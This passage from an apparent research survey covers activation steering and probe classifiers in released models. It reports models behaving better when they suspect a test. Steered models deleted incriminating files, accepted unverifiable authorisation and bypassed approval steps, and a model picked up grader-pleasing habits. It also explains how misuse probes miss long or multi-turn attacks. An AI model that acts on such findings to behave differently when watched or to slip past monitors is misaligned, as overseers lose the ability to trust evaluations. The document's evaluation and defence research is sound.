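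An editor could make its own training data. Given a description of the task and inputs without labels, it reached 93% on new items, compared with 94% when it had labels. In a model with 7 billion parameters, six completed edits averaged 89.7%, while LoRA averaged 73.0%. The 89.7% average leaves out unfinished attempts. The paper concludes overall that editing by language models makes changes easier to read but not more accurate.

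*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing networks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall. On the 38 tasks that it and GPT-6.1 Sol both attempted, Claude scored 0.546 and GPT scored 0.568. Both models could interpret small networks and write ones that control simple systems, but could not yet repair language models reliably. Astra's success with Qwen is therefore not typical of what current agents can do with a faulty language model.

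### Judges, tuning and missed failures

The search for interventions is unusually easy to automate for looping and mathematics, because a program can detect repeated lines and check answers. For most traits, such as sycophancy or honesty, the pipeline depends on a language model's judgement at several points.

If similar models write the examples and judge the answers, they may share a mistake. Suppose both treat sycophancy as giving compliments. The first model writes flattering examples, the resulting vector makes answers more flattering, and the judge gives those answers high scores. The pipeline appears to work, although the vector might have no effect on whether the steered model agrees with false claims. Discarding low-scoring examples would not help, because the judge would keep the ones that reflect the same mistake.

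A second judge can catch some of these mistakes. *Where Steering Signals Come From* used a Qwen judge and compared a sample of its decisions with independent labels. It also rescored all the answers with a Gemma model, and the main pattern stayed the same. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so a sample of human ratings is still useful.

Automated tuning makes it easy to test many settings and report the best one, which tends to overstate how well steering works. Suppose 20 settings all have a true success rate of 50%, and a pipeline tests each on a separate set of 50 questions. By chance alone, the best setting would score about 63% on average, but it would score only about 50% on new questions. Syed picked the combined edit's strength from three options using the test problems. The edit's score of 62.2% may therefore be slightly too high, although the quarter-strength version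 also did well, at 59.8%.

A more capable search can fit the test in less obvious ways. When language models wrote task vectors into weights, their edits worked across different wordings of the task only if the models knew in advance that they would be scored on those wordings. Otherwise, the edits met the stated test without producing a general ability. This is a problem for anyone who wants an automated search to find interventions for situations they have not thought of.

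Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm steering does to written answers. A pipeline that uses such a benchmark to set the steering strength may set it too high, because the model can still pick the right letter when it no longer writes well.

Many automated pipelines still produce the same kind of vector as manual methods. A persona vector, for example, is a difference between two average activations, and Braun and colleagues found that such vectors shifted the model's behavior in the wrong direction on roughly a third of test questions. An automated pipeline can produce hundreds of vectors with this fault in an afternoon. The same tools could also write thousands of test questions and record a vector's effect on each one, but a pipeline that keeps only the average score loses this information.

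An automated search also needs a rule for stopping when it finds no good intervention. MERA, for example, steers only if the improvement on separate questions is large enough. Agents that search more freely have no such rule unless someone adds one. In Marasini and colleagues' tests, even the best agents could not distinguish impossible edits from difficult ones.

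## Steering and classifiers in released models

Researchers tested most of the interventions described so far on open models, many of them small. What companies do in their own products is harder to find out because they publish only selected details. Google uses classifiers that read activations to watch for misuse of Gemini, and Anthropic has tested similar classifiers on real traffic. Anthropic mainly uses steering to test models before release. It also offered the public a steered model for a day and named steering vectors as a possible part of a safeguard that it withdrew within days.

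### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. It then let anyone talk to a version of the model with that feature turned up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, says that the model suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and that it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, saved a recipe in which the model included pouring warm chocolate over the bridge while keeping it open to pedestrians. Anthropic warned users not to expect reasonable responses and took the model offline after about 24 hours.

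The demonstration showed that a large commercial model could still write fluently with one feature turned up. It is weak evidence that steering is useful, because Anthropic chose a strength that made the effect obvious, and the model brought up the bridge even when it was irrelevant. Anthropic stressed that it had not used a system prompt or fine-tuning, but it did not test whether either would have produced the same effect. It also took no measurements, so a subtle side effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's later study of 29 features in the same model found such side effects.

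### A hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has extra safeguards. Most of these safeguards send requests they detect as risky, such as some about cybersecurity or biology, to a weaker model and notify the user.

The safeguard for requests for help with building advanced language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them, originally worked differently. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's original description, which said that Fable would still answer, but the safeguard would make it less effective and users would not be told. Possible methods included changing the prompt, using steering vectors and making small trained changes to the weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about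 0.03% of traffic.

The description lists steering vectors only as an example, so we don't know whether any user received a steered answer. If Anthropic did use them here, this was gated steering in a released product, and it was meant to damage the model's abilities, which researchers normally try to avoid.

Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either carry out a request or openly refuse it. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would visibly send these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as well. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and be narrower, with very few false alarms.

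Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), which covers the two models' safety and abilities, adds that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched did not increase signs of distress.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful actions in 100 scenarios designed to elicit them, for example with a chance to delete incriminating files. But in over 80% of the scenarios, its output mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic used steering to find out how much treating the scenarios as possible tests affected the model's behaviour.

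For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on that model, researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent the suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against one vector at a time, at every token, and repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios.

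| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations (100) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the temptation scenarios, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but most produced harmful actions in no more than 5% of cases. The researchers also steered against ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and led to no harmful actions. That is good evidence that the results were not just due to disturbing the model. The control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because their lengths differed from those of the random features.

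In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. After the researchers steered against a vector for being tested, it deleted them, so an unspoken suspicion of a test may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model showed no visible reasoning about whether it should delete the files, so steering may instead have made it reason less well. Anthropic also could not rule out that some vectors combined suspicion of a test with a tendency to behave ethically.

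The evidence from Mythos 5 is less clear. The researchers tested three steering vectors in 200 scenarios in which another model played the user. They compared these with five control vectors made from pairs of sentences on unrelated topics, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Only the vector made from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed both reduced mentions of tests and clearly increased misaligned behaviour. The controls did not consistently reduce mentions of tests, but some increased misaligned behaviour by a similar amount, so that increase alone doesn't show that suspicion of a test had been holding the model back.

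The main vector's largest effects were on accepting authorisation the model could not verify and on bypassing approval steps. The model often noted the problem in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested may affect whether it acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

The researchers also used steering to study the effects of training. In some coding exercises, part of the model's reward depended on how a grader model judged its behaviour. Steering an earlier version of Mythos 5 against vectors for being graded made it hedge less about minor decisions, draw less attention to its own good conduct, and declare less often that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that it had learned some of these habits because the grader rewarded them.

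These vectors may not capture everything a model represents about being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text without changing them. For Mythos 5, the tool's measure of test awareness correlated only weakly with scores based on the three vectors. A model could therefore still suspect a test after researchers suppress one of the vectors.

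### Probes for misuse in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The probes they studied read the activations from a user's request at one middle layer. These probes can trigger a separate safeguard but do not steer the model.

Long requests were the main difficulty. The researchers trained most of their probes on short requests, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on requests that contained whole codebases, often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and 9,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is −0.94, so the request looks harmless.

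Their selected probe instead calculates a weighted average for every run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average, which would be 5 in the example. The table compares this probe with other detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
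| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

Taking a maximum also increases the risk of false alarms on longer texts, because there are more chances for a high score. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long requests. The selected probe avoided this problem but still missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

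The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When the researchers used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Flash, they got fewer errors than with either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

### Probes in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's earlier safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used separate language models to read the text. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these safeguards added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made the system use much less compute by running a linear probe first.

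The probe reads activations from every layer as the model writes its answer. It uses a running average of its scores, so one odd token is unlikely to trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A high enough final score blocks the answer, so the second classifier can correct a false alarm from the probe. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did.

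The researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, in some cases correctly.

| System | Relative cost | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
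| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in their comparison, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, and two systems without a probe refused slightly less often than the new one. The clear benefit of the probe was that it reduced computation. The new system was also the hardest to defeat in adversarial testing, but this comparison rests on very few serious failures, with one in about 198,000 attempts for the new system and five in 569,000 for the two-stage system without a probe.

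### What steering and detection require in a product

Steering and probes both need access to a model's activations, and for a closed model, only the company that serves it has that access. A probe only reads the activations, while steering also has to change them before the later layers run.

Adding a fixed vector takes less computation than running a probe or a separate classifier, so speed does not explain why companies have favoured detection. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. But timing matters more for steering. A detector can stop an answer halfway through if it finds a problem, whereas steering changes only the tokens that come after it starts, unless the system goes back and rewrites the earlier ones.

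The two techniques also fail differently. A false alarm from Anthropic's probe usually triggers only a second check, but a mistake by the whole system leaves the user with a refusal or a weaker model, which can be a serious nuisance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of ordinary programming tasks, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts and handed them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. A user who sees the switch can rephrase the request or complain, whereas a user who doesn't know that an answer was steered may trust it even if it is bad.

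A detector's decisions are easier to check afterwards than the effects of steering. The company can store each score, have someone read the conversation, and calculate how often the detector was right. To check a steered answer, it would have to run the model again without the vector, probably several times because the wording varies between runs, and then judge whether steering improved the answer.

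Most of these difficulties matter less in testing before release, because no user is waiting for the answer or relying on it, and researchers can repeat each scenario with control vectors. They can still learn something about the model from a steering vector that would be too unreliable for a product.

### What companies have not disclosed

The error rates for Google's probes come from prepared test sets, so they don't show how often the deployed versions interrupt real users. Anthropic's 0.05% comes from real traffic, but the system was not acting on its decisions. Anthropic's overview of Fable 5's safeguards calls them classifiers but doesn't say whether they read activations or text. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later release, likewise describes Fable as Mythos with classifiers added. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses a quick classifier followed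 by one that needs more compute. They describe the first as detecting the topic of a request but do not mention activations.

It is even harder to know how much steering companies use. Gated methods and persona vectors have worked in experiments, but we can't tell from that whether any product contains them. A company can build a fixed vector into a model's biases, and users of a closed model could not directly detect it. The public learned of the possible use of steering in Fable 5 because Anthropic mentioned it in the system card.
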